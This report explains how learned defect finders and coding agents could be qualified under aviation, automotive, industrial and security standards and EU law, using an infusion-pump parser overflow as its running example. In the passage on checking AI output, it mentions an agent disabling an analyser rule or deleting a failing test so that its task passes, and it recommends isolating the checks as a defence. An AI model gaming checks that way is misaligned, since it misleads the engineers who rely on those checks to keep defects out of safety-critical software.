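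For TCL 2 and TCL 3, the standard offers four ways to qualify a tool. A project can show that the tool has a documented and relevant history of use, evaluate the process used to develop it, validate it by testing it against the project's needs, or choose a tool developed under a safety standard. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

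### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508-3 sorts development tools into three classes. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, gives examples of each:

| Class | Effect of a tool error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot contribute to the program that runs in the product | Text editor |
| T2 | Can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one | Static analyser, coverage measurement |
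| T3 | Can create a defect in the program | Optimising compiler |

A project must justify its choice of tools. For each T3 tool, it needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. It must also record tool validation and provide effective measures against product failures caused by faults in the tool.

EL-Sayed criticises the scheme because its requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the product's safety integrity level, or SIL. A planned third edition would change this. EL-Sayed's 2024 outline combines the possible effect of a tool error, the safety impact of the product and the means of detecting the error. The result is a required level of confidence from 1 to 4. For the highest safety impact, the levels are:

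| Tool error | Project detects it in the tool's direct input or output | Project detects it in data derived from them | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a defect undetected | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Inserts a defect | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An engineer who reads the same source code as the defect finder can detect an overflow that the tool missed. This review checks the tool's direct input, while a test of the compiled program checks data derived from that input. Level 1 mainly requires a plan for using the tool and documentation for its users. Level 4 also strongly recommends evidence of how the supplier designed and tested the tool's individual parts.

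### One defect finder, three uses

Suppose a team wants to use one learned defect finder on its most critical software, which is level A in an aircraft or ASIL D in a car. The tool's weights and settings are the same in every row of this table.

| Use | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reviewer, with every existing check kept | No qualification | TCL 1, no qualification | T2 |
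| Replacement for manual code review | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team also drops other checks | TCL 2 or TCL 3 if later checks may not catch a missed defect | T2 |
| Automatic repair without independent verification | TQL-1 | TCL 3 | T3 |
| Automatic repair with full independent verification | No qualification | TCL 1, no qualification | T3 |

A tool used as an extra reviewer only adds findings. The team still reads all the code and runs all the tests, so no DO-178C objective depends on the tool reporting no defects. Under ISO 26262, the team can argue that the same checks as before could still catch a defect the tool misses. But the argument fails if engineers read the rest of the code less carefully once the tool has commented. An experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests this could happen, because reviewers concentrated on the places where GPT-4 had already commented.

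If a clean result from the tool replaces an engineer's reading of the parser, DO-178C's criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5. The team might also drop its tests with overlong names because the tool reported no overflows in the source code. Those tests examine the compiled program, which the tool did not analyze, so criterion 2 applies and the tool needs the stricter TQL-4.

When an agent repairs code automatically, its output becomes part of the product. An aircraft project can leave the agent unqualified, as it does its compiler, if the repaired code is independently verified; otherwise the agent would need qualification at Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1). For the parser, verification has to show that the changed function rejects every name longer than 64 bytes and still displays shorter ones.

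What a standard requires of a tool generally depends on how the tool is used. IEC 61508-3 is a partial exception because it classes a defect finder as T2 whether or not engineers still review the code. A team that keeps its manual reviews and tests can count them among its measures against tool faults, while a team that has dropped them needs other measures. The planned third edition would make the required level depend explicitly on this difference.

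A tool can move from one row to another without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, the tool was an extra check until the second review was limited to flagged functions, when it replaced that review for all the other functions. An assessor would therefore need a record of the checks the team has dropped since introducing the tool, as well as the tool's documentation.

None of these classifications depends on whether the tool contains a neural network. The technology matters once a use requires qualification and the team must produce the evidence.

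### Operational requirements and failure modes

DO-330 begins with the tool operational requirements, which describe what the project needs from the tool. Pothon explains that they need to cover only the functions the project will use. One requirement might be that the defect finder reports every `memcpy` call whose length comes from a network message, unless the program first compares that length with the buffer's size.

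A static analyser that misses such a call has a bug or a documented limitation. A neural network can't be guaranteed to find every such call, so the team would have to specify a detection rate, such as 95%. The network could then meet its requirements while missing one overflow in twenty.

A detection rate below 100% need not rule the tool out, because human reviewers miss defects too, as Tufano and colleagues' experiment showed. A team could test its own reviewers and the tool on the same code to find out whether the tool provides at least as much confidence. The team would have to compare the results separately for each important type of defect, because the tool could have a better average and still miss every defect of a type that the reviewers usually catch.

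At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the developer must describe all the tool's functions, and any function that does not trace to an operational requirement must be analysed. This is manageable for a classifier that takes a piece of source code and returns a score, but nobody can write a complete list of what a general language model does, because it can also translate novels, write exploits and answer medical questions.

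The tool requirements must also identify failure modes and define the tool's response to each, to prevent wrong output. An analyser that runs out of memory can stop with an error message instead of reporting that it found no defects. The LineVul classifier returns a normal score even if an overflow lies beyond its 512-token limit. The team can fix this with a few lines of conventional code that reject longer functions. But the team can't add a similar check for an unsafe hand-written copy loop that the network fails to flag, because the loop gets the same low score as sound code.

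Even at TQL-5, the project has to analyse the tool's known problems and decide whether they affect its operational requirements. Research has already identified some problems for deep-learning tools, including sensitivity to comments and to misleading statements about the code, but testing is the only way to find new ones. The supplier of a conventional analyser can also search its source code for every place where a known bug could have an effect, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

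### Versions and repeated runs

According to EL-Sayed, IEC 61508-3 requires a project to qualify each new version of a development tool. DO-330 lets a project reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the required qualification level is no stricter. The assessment template from CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing conformity with IEC 61508, requires configuration control for all tools that create, test or otherwise act on the safety-related software. It also requires the ability to rebuild earlier versions of that software.

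A classifier that the team runs on its own computers can meet these conditions if the team stores the weights and the surrounding software and changes neither. For a hosted model, the team needs a contract that fixes the exact version and guarantees access to it for long enough. If the model becomes unavailable, the team can still rebuild the pump's software from the stored source code, including code that the model wrote, but it can't repeat the model's review of that code.

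Qualifying a new version also takes more work when the tool is a neural network. The FAA requires an analysis of how a change affects a qualified tool. The developer of a conventional analyser may show that a change to the report layout leaves every detection rule untouched. Retraining a network can alter all its weights, so the team cannot identify a part that needs no new tests. For an agent, a change to the instructions or the harness may have equally broad effects.

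Tests also need repeatable results to be useful. Suppose an agent finds each of ten known defects in 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A single validation run will find all ten only about 35% of the time:

```
0.9^10 ≈ 0.35
```

An unchanged agent could therefore pass one day and fail the next. The team could instead specify five runs and count a defect as found if any run reports it. For a defect that the agent finds in 60% of runs, this raises the chance of detection to about 99%. But five runs produce more false alarms, and they do not help with a defect that the agent never recognises. The qualification would have to cover the five-run procedure, so engineers could not save time by running the agent only once.

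### Validation tests and supplier access

At TQL-5, the user can do all the qualification work without data from the supplier. Pothon describes two validation steps. The user first reviews whether the operational requirements justify the intended reliance on the tool, then runs the tool in the environment where the project will use it. For an agent, that environment includes the project's repository, the agent's permissions and the programs it can call, so a supplier's benchmark score from a different harness would not be enough.

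It is hard to decide what a passed test shows. If a static analyser reports an unchecked copy in ten test programs, its developer can point to the rule that produced all ten warnings and explain which other programs the rule covers. A classifier that flags the same ten programs may have responded only to the word `memcpy`. A team using the classifier therefore needs many more tests, with varied code, repaired versions that the classifier should not flag, and newly written examples that cannot have been in its training data.

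The stricter aviation tool qualification levels require evidence that normally only the supplier has. When a project buys a commercial tool, DO-330 typically makes the tool's developer responsible for designing the tool and verifying its design. Many suppliers of conventional tools sell qualification packages that contain this evidence. The buyer may add missing evidence, but it cannot reconstruct how another company trained a large language model.

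Two of the four tool qualification methods in ISO 26262 also depend heavily on the supplier. One evaluates the tool's development process, and the other requires the tool to have been developed under a safety standard. A project without access to the supplier can still test the tool or rely on a documented history of its use. That history has to be relevant, so use by millions of people writing websites would be little evidence that a tool can find overflows in a pump's software.

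Pothon describes a cautious way to build such a history. A project first qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 and keeps its other verification steps. Over time, it records whether those steps find errors that the tool missed. If they never do, the project may propose dropping them and use the records to support qualification at TQL-4.

This approach suits a learned tool because the team stays protected while it collects evidence. In the earlier example, such records would have shown that the second engineer's review was still necessary. A record of reviews that found nothing more would be weaker evidence if engineers had stopped reading carefully or the supplier had replaced the model halfway through.

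### Does any clause demand an explanation?

None of the three schemes requires a tool to explain an individual result. In aviation, a TQL-5 tool can be a complete black box. Stricter levels require documents about the tool's requirements, architecture and tests, but these describe the tool and don't explain why it flagged a particular function. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508-3 focus on possible tool errors, ways to detect them and evidence that the tool works as intended.

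Explainability does appear in newer guidance on AI. Seres lists it as one of four quality goals for language models in avionics and space projects, alongside accuracy, consistency and alignment with the user's intent. Seres relates these goals to a machine-learning handbook from ECSS, the European organisation for space standards. The handbook is advisory, so it does not make explanations a condition of qualification.

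An explanation can still help a team produce the evidence it needs. If an attribution method repeatedly highlights code comments, the team can list sensitivity to comments as a known problem and design tests for it. An assessor could rely on those tests even if the attribution method were unfaithful. But the assessor could not use a convincing explanation of one finding to determine how often the tool misses defects.

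### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Most functional-safety standards predate modern neural networks, and some explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems. ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 in 2024 to give engineers guidance on AI that these standards lack. Most of its advice concerns AI inside products, but its scope includes AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions.

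The report, in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, classifies each application along two lines. The usage level describes the role of the AI. Two levels apply if engineers use it only during development:

- Usage level B1 applies if automated decision-making of the function developed with AI is possible.
- Usage level B2 applies if no automated decision-making of the function is possible.

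These definitions are open to interpretation, but an agent that writes the pump's dosing code most naturally falls under B1, because its output determines what the pump does automatically. A defect finder that only reports to an engineer would be at B2. The report does not discuss a review tool whose clean results replace a human check, although that tool's mistakes can also reach the product.

The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI. A component belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards are not enough but additional methods can reduce the risk as much as necessary. It belongs to Class III if no known set of methods is sufficient.

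Parts of one tool can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that perform a network's calculations may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. Testing the libraries thoroughly would show that the computer multiplies the weights correctly, but not that the weights can distinguish a checked copy from an unchecked one.

For Class II, the report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" at both B1 and B2. Project engineers have to work out that set from existing standards and the report's advice. The classification therefore helps a team describe its problem but gives it no equivalent of DO-330's 14 objectives. The classification also assumes that training is complete before use at these levels, so a defect finder that kept learning from the engineers' decisions would not fit.

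TR 5469 treats explainability as part of the general evaluation of an AI system. It warns that an explanation can be clear but inaccurate, so a project that wanted to submit explanations as evidence would first have to test whether they were faithful. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text also notes that enforcing a sufficient explanation for every Class II system is currently impractical. Heat maps of a network's internal units may help with verification and audits, but an explanation drawn from the middle layers alone cannot justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it.

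### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

The certification company Nemko notes that TR 5469 is informative guidance rather than a mandatory standard. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to the British standards body BSI, the joint working group includes experts in AI and in functional safety.

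Part 1 will set requirements for using AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. "Verify" matters for defect finders because TR 5469's scope mentions only design and development. The specification would accompany existing functional-safety standards, so a car manufacturer would still have to follow ISO 26262.

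The latest recorded stage of the work is a committee draft of the examples, on which voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft, and its content can still change. For now, a team that needs approval for a tool has to use the established schemes and agree with its assessor on how to apply them.

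Some researchers doubt that this work will soon provide what engineers need. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) examined TR 5469 in a paper titled *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. TR 5469's classification gives some support for that view, because it has no solution for Class III and leaves the requirements for Class II largely to each project. But a technical report was never meant to contain binding requirements, and the established schemes already cover a learned tool whose output the team fully verifies.

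### Can a project rely on a language model?

One answer is that a tool's inner workings do not matter if someone verifies its output. DO-178C's treatment of compilers directly supports this view. When an agent repairs the parser, the team reviews the change, tests it and, if possible, proves that the copy stays within the buffer. Those checks do not depend on whether the agent understood the defect.

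Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, applies this approach to almost all of software development under ISO 26262. AI tools would design the software, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. The project would classify each tool and validate its output with conventional methods, such as static analysis and code coverage measurements. Slotosch expects only a few human interventions to remain, but acknowledges that the proposal is mainly theoretical and lacks practical experience.

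Its success depends on how many errors the conventional checks can find. Code coverage measures which parts of a program the tests have run. A single test with a ten-byte name runs every line of the original `store_drug_name`, giving 100% coverage, but the overflow remains. A static analyser with a suitable rule would find this defect, but neither static analysis nor code coverage would detect that an AI had misunderstood what nurses need to see on the display.

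The conventional checker also becomes more important. If the team accepts AI-written code because an analyser found no errors, it may have to qualify the analyser. DO-330 includes advice on using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. Pothon lists what the team must consider:

- whether the qualified tool covers every verification objective for the output
- whether the team runs it under the conditions for which it is qualified
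- whether one error could affect both tools
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one

An agent with permission to edit the repository might switch off an analyser's rule or delete a failing test to complete its task. The team should therefore run these checks in a separate environment with settings the agent cannot change.

NASA-funded research offers a precedent for qualifying the program that checks a tool's output instead of the more complicated tool itself. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) studied model checkers, programs that search a system's possible states for violations of a property. It investigated having the model checker produce a proof certificate that a separate program can check. A case study in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues) showed that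 this was feasible for a model checker called Kind 2. A learned tool that writes proofs could fit the same arrangement, since the project would rely on the qualified proof checker.

Seres is more pessimistic about qualification itself and describes DO-330 qualification as "currently not feasible for LLMs". In the presentation, Seres therefore asks teams to trace and review everything a model generates. Slotosch's position is similar in that it also relies on checking the output, but Seres gives human review a larger role.

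Seres's claim is convincing for TQL-1 to TQL-4 when the model is a closed commercial product, because the project lacks the supplier's development evidence and nobody can fully describe the functions of a general model. It is less convincing for TQL-5, where the user doesn't need that evidence. A team could fix the model's version, limit it to one narrow task and test it in the project's environment. The results might still be too poor or too variable, but the team can find that out by testing. Seres also recommends specialised models that a project verifies separately for each use, which would bring them closer to meeting these conditions.

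Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the automotive engineering society SAE, classify uses of language models by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable the resulting items are, rather than giving one answer for all models. Impact and observability resemble ISO 26262's tool impact and error detection, while autonomy is an additional criterion that matters for agents. An agent that proposes one change at a time for review lets the engineer decide at each step, but one that works through a hundred changes overnight may leave a result too large to review properly. Thomas and Wagner also warn against both relying too much on these tools and rejecting them without good reason.

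Checking a tool's output works much less well when the tool reports no defects. The Forum for Aeronautical Software allows a project to leave a checking tool unqualified only if independent verification also confirms the activity that the tool replaces. If an agent reports no overflows in 10,000 functions, an engineer would have to search those functions again by some other means. The result would then be well supported, but the agent would not have saved the team any review work.

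## What do security standards and laws require of development tools?

Safety standards focus on the mistakes a tool can make. Security standards also cover whether an attacker could tamper with the tool and whether the team follows up on the tool's findings.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its tool requirements, called ALC_TAT, state that "each development tool used for implementation shall be well-defined". Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives programming languages, compilers and computer-aided design systems as examples of such tools. The product's developer must supply documentation that unambiguously defines every statement in the source code and every option that could change the result. The evaluator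 then records a verdict.

Few languages meet this standard completely. In C, for example, the effect of writing past the end of `name` is undefined. In such cases the evaluator gives an inconclusive verdict until examining the source code shows whether the problematic constructs introduce vulnerabilities.

ALC_TAT has three levels. Level 1 covers the tool documentation. At level 2, the evaluator also checks that programmers follow written coding rules, normally by visiting the site and interviewing staff. Level 3 extends both checks to outside contributors. The level depends on how much assurance the product's developer wants to claim, not on the harm a tool error could cause.

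ALC_TAT probably does not cover a defect finder, because it is not a tool "used for implementation" in the ordinary sense. An agent that writes code is a harder case, because no manual can define exactly what the instruction "repair the parser" will produce. The developer could argue that the agent replaces a programmer, and that the implementation tools are still C and the compiler. The methodology does not settle this question, but it warns that tool-generated code may lack a desired security property and says the coding rules should explain how to avoid such problems.

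Under a separate set of requirements, ALC_TDA, developers record what goes into the product when they build it. The record lists a unique identifier for each source item, the time and the originator. Developers must protect this list from unauthorised changes, for instance with a digital signature. However, the originator can be an organisation, so the record need not show that an agent wrote `store_drug_name`.

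### ISO/SAE 21434 and IEC 62443-4-1

ISO/SAE 21434 is the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Clause 5.4.5 requires a company to manage the tools that can influence a vehicle's cybersecurity, including compilers and static analysers. Suitable measures include following the user manual, controlling access and confirming that the tool is authentic. The company must keep evidence that it manages these tools. The standard also recommends that the company be able to reproduce its development environment for as long as it provides security support, which is difficult if a tool depends on a model that its supplier can withdraw.

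Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, combines this clause with ISO 26262, as its *Concept Description* explains. The project gives each tool a confidence level from the safety standard. According to its *Tool Management Work Products*, a verification report also covers security topics such as user manuals, access control and malware protection. Only the safety classification determines how much qualification the tool needs.

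IEC 62443-4-1 covers the secure development of industrial control products. It requires manufacturers to protect their development environment and to run static analysis with a tool if one exists for the programming language. They must track each security issue until they close it, but they may leave a problem unrepaired if the remaining risk is below a level they set in advance. This produces a list of issues with an assessment and a decision for each. A manufacturer could use a learned defect finder alongside its static analyser without having to show how many overflows either tool misses.

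### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of recommended practices for software producers. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, updated in April 2026, lists version 1.1 as final. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision from December 2025.

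Under the draft, organisations should choose their tools according to the risks, check each tool's integrity and origin, and monitor its logs. Tools should also generate records that show how the team follows secure practices. During code review or analysis, the team should "record and triage all discovered issues" in its issue tracker, which would include the finding about the parser. In one of the framework's examples, a person reviews a static analyser's results, but none of the examples are mandatory.

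The draft adds a recommendation that organisations periodically review earlier decisions, particularly decisions not to issue a software update. Such a review could reopen the parser finding if a new caller had made the reason for dismissing it untrue.

The framework's AI profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), addresses only organisations that develop AI models, build them into software or buy the resulting systems. It recommends that a tool supplier check for poisoned training data, record where the data came from and test the model again after retraining. It also recommends setting criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

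The profile treats human-written and AI-generated code alike because it assumes that developers will check all code before using it. It also suggests checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human in the loop, but only as a "consideration", which ranks below a recommendation.

### Comparison with safety standards

| Standard or framework | Main duty concerning tools | Record |
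|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Use well-defined implementation tools | Tool documentation and the evaluator's verdict |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Manage tools that can influence cybersecurity | Evidence of tool management |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Protect the development environment; analyse code and track issues | Issues, assessments and decisions |
| NIST SSDF | Select, secure and monitor tools; triage their findings | Tool logs, issue tracker entries and approvals |

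None of these four has tool levels like those in aviation and automotive standards, which depend on the possible effects of a tool error. The SSDF recommends that organisations consider risk but leaves them to decide how. None of the four requires a measured rate of missed defects.

An attacker can adapt to a tool, so a miss rate measured on old code may not hold. Security standards also expect several overlapping checks, such as code analysis, fuzzing and attempts to break into the product. But the SSDF lets an organisation choose code review by people, analysis by tools or both. A team could therefore weaken the overlap by replacing its reviewers with a learned tool without showing that the tool finds as many defects, which DO-178C would not allow.

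### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It excludes products under the EU's medical-device and vehicle-safety regulations, and certified aviation products. If the same parser runs in an infusion pump, a car, an aircraft and an industrial controller, the Act covers only the controller. The pump falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires software to be developed according to the state of the art, including risk management, information security and verification.

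The controller's manufacturer will have to identify and document vulnerabilities, repair them without delay and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews". It must also list the product's software components, which do not include an agent that wrote some of the code. The technical documentation must describe the product's design, the cybersecurity risk assessment, the process for handling vulnerabilities and the test results. The manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. Authorities can request internal documents, which could include the reasons for dismissing a finding.

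Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An agent's finding does not trigger this duty by itself, because the Act requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the vulnerability.

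### The EU AI Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment and law enforcement. A code-analysis tool normally belongs to neither group, because it runs on engineers' computers and not inside the regulated product. It could become high-risk if a company used its findings to evaluate programmers' performance, since monitoring workers is a listed purpose.

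The transparency duties in Article 50 apply more widely and, under the 2024 text, start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed more time for some existing generative systems and later dates for high-risk systems, so suppliers need to check the current consolidated text for their deadlines.

Under Article 50, suppliers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it usually will be to an engineer who starts a coding agent. Suppliers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial in a form that computers can detect, except for tools that only assist with standard editing. This requirement doesn't cover a classifier's numerical score, but it probably covers an agent's written report. The Act doesn't specify whether source code counts as text. The mark would show only that an AI system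 produced the output, not why the tool reported a finding.

Suppliers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The summary may help an auditor understand what kinds of data a model was trained on, but it will not identify the examples that influenced the parser finding.

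### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules on compensation for defective products and expressly includes software. EU countries must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Evidence about software can be hard for an outsider to obtain, so Article 9 allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask a court to order its disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

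Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to keep its provenance records long after the supplier has withdrawn the model.

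### Does any of them require an explanation?

These standards and laws require records and make an organisation responsible for the product, but none of them requires a tool to explain why it reported a particular defect. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer takes responsibility by signing a declaration of conformity. The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance.

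Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as the rejection of a loan application. It applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, so it does not cover a development tool's finding about a C function.

Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive lets a court require the manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form. For the pump, the manufacturer might have to turn thousands of lines of agent logs into a clear account of what the agent reported and what the engineer did. It could do this without knowing what caused the model's output.

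### A correct finding that the manufacturer dismissed

Suppose an agent reports the overflow in January 2027. An engineer dismisses the finding on the mistaken grounds that "every caller checks the length". The manufacturer sells the pump in March, and a long drug name later stops it during an infusion, injuring the patient.

Under the new Directive, the pump is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a pump that stops because of a long drug name would probably fail that test. The patient's claim does not depend on why the engineer dismissed the finding. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence would fail here because the agent had reported the defect.

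The patient might also sue for negligence under national law, where the engineer's reason for dismissing the finding could matter a great deal. An engineer who read every caller and misunderstood one is easier to defend than an engineer who never opened the code. A misleading explanation from the tool might help show how a careful engineer made the mistake, but the manufacturer would still be responsible for the pump.

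A record of the dismissal can therefore help the claimant, so a company may be tempted not to keep one. But without records, the company cannot show that it investigated the finding properly, and withholding existing records can lead the court to presume a defect.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires the industrial controller's manufacturer to supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act does not define "known". An authority could argue that the manufacturer knew about the overflow because it had received a correct report, and the manufacturer could answer that it honestly believed the report was false. That answer would be much stronger with a record that someone had tested the claim, for example by sending a 200-byte name.

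### A defect that the tool missed

Now suppose that the classifier scored the parser 0.31 and nobody else noticed the overflow. There is no finding to explain or decision to review, but the patient has the same claim under the Directive.

The tool's failure to detect the overflow would not prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The Directive's recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not to what the manufacturer knew. A conventional static analyser or a test with a long name could have revealed this overflow, so the defence would almost certainly fail. The manufacturer could not use the Directive to recover its losses from the tool's supplier, because only natural persons can claim under it. Any recovery would depend mainly on the manufacturer's contract with the supplier and on national law.

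For the controller, the important question would be whether the manufacturer's tests and reviews were "effective". The Act sets no maximum miss rate, but a manufacturer that replaced its second reviewer with the classifier would need some evidence that this was reasonable, such as a comparison of the two on the same code. It would also need to show which functions the classifier processed and which other checks the team kept.

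When the team repairs the overflow, Booth and colleagues recommend that it also find the root cause, search for similar vulnerabilities and change its process so that they do not recur. If the classifier missed the overflow because the faulty line lay beyond its 512-token limit, the team should check every other function that exceeds the limit, including those in products it has already sold.

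## Which assurance methods from other safety fields could carry over?

A manufacturer that replaces its second reviewer with a classifier has to justify the change, but the safety and security standards offer little guidance on what evidence to provide about a neural network. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long had to justify relying on systems that nobody can test completely. Several of their methods could apply to a learned analysis tool, though each depends on conditions that the tool may not meet.

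### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a top claim, such as "software failures in the pump will not harm a patient", into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test report, a proof or other evidence. Developers of critical systems have used assurance cases for more than fifty years, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

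A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Suppose the pump's team cites passed tests as evidence that no drug name can overflow the parser's buffer. A 65-byte name that crashes the pump is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false. If every test used a name shorter than 20 bytes, that is an undercutting defeater, because the tests do not support the claim, though it might still be true.

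Lin and colleagues conclude from their survey that engineers should judge a language model's capability through an assurance case instead of a single benchmark score. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps teams write such a case for a machine-learned component. At each of six stages, the team gathers evidence and fills in a template argument. The researchers designed AMLAS for networks inside autonomous systems, such as a car's pedestrian detector.

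| AMLAS stage | Evidence for the pump's defect finder | Possible with a closed commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How engineers will use the tool, and what could reach the pump if it fails | Yes |
| Safety requirements | A maximum miss rate for unchecked copies; verdicts that do not depend on variable names | Yes |
| Data | Training and test functions that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | For test data only |
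| Model learning | Reasons for the choice of network and training method | No |
| Verification | Results on examples that the network's developers never had | Yes, if the team writes new examples |
| Deployment | Results in the team's real workflow, and a plan for noticing errors | Yes |

A team that trains its own classifier can complete every stage of AMLAS. With a commercial agent, the assurance argument lacks evidence about the training data and learning process, and the team can only compensate with more testing. AMLAS also takes its requirements from the safety analysis of the product that contains the network. A defect finder is not part of that product, so the team has to derive the requirements from an analysis of its own development process.

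### A case for the defect finder as second reviewer

Suppose one engineer reviews every change to the pump's C code, and the team wants the defect finder to replace a second engineer. The top claim is that this replacement will not let more defects into the released software. A compact case might rest on five supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The tool examines every changed function | A log of processed functions; a script sends functions that are too long for the tool to an engineer |
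| 2. The tool catches at least as many of the first reviewer's misses as the second engineer | On 60 old defects that first reviewers had missed, the tool caught 45 and the engineer 42 |
| 3. Engineers resolve the tool's findings correctly | A crashing input for each confirmed overflow; a colleague rechecks a sample of dismissed findings |
| 4. The first reviewer remains as careful as before | The reviewer finishes before seeing the tool's results and still catches as many planted defects |
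| 5. The team uses the same tool that it tested | Stored weights and settings, which a script compares with the test version at every run |

Claim 2 is the weakest. The tool caught 75% of the defects and the engineer 70%, but 60 defects are too few to establish which is better. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 percentage points in the engineer's favour to 21 in the tool's.

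A closer look at the sample could also reveal a rebutting defeater. Suppose six of the 60 defects were in hand-written copy loops, and the tool missed all six while the engineer caught five. The tool would then be worse than the engineer at finding a type of defect that can crash the pump, despite its better total.

There are also undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the old defects came from public code, the tool's training data may have included their repairs. Somebody eventually found all 60 defects, so they provide little evidence about defects that are hard for anyone to find.

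The team could narrow the claim to exclude functions that copy data in a loop, and keep the second engineer for those. The tool caught 83% of the remaining 54 defects and the engineer caught 69%. But the team chose this exclusion after seeing where the tool had failed, which biases the result in the tool's favor. The team needs newly written defects to test the narrower claim fairly.

An assurance case can be trusted only as far as its writers have searched for defeaters, which are reasons its argument might be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. The danger of missing defeaters is greater for a learned tool, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it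 can fail and a language model can easily write hundreds of pages of persuasive safety arguments.

### Language models as reviewers of assurance cases

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help find weaknesses in assurance cases. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four cases against four criteria, such as whether the argument was understandable and whether it withstood criticism. With three prompt styles and five runs of each, the models produced 960 reviews.

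One case was for an infusion pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. It included a claim that the developers had dealt with the danger of overinfusion, but no supporting argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini found it too, but wrongly reported that a claim about underinfusion was also unsupported, apparently because the two claims had the same label.

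The models' average ratings of the cases were similar, but their ratings of individual cases differed. In nine of 12 comparisons, their agreement was slightly worse than chance. All four models sometimes invented details, such as parts of an argument that did not exist. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative.

Yu and colleagues had no expert reviews to use as correct answers, so a co-author rated the models' output. These ratings do not measure how many weaknesses the models missed. A team can use a model to suggest defeaters, since a person can check each one, but a model's failure to find weaknesses is poor evidence that the assurance case is sound. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary, though newer models may do better.

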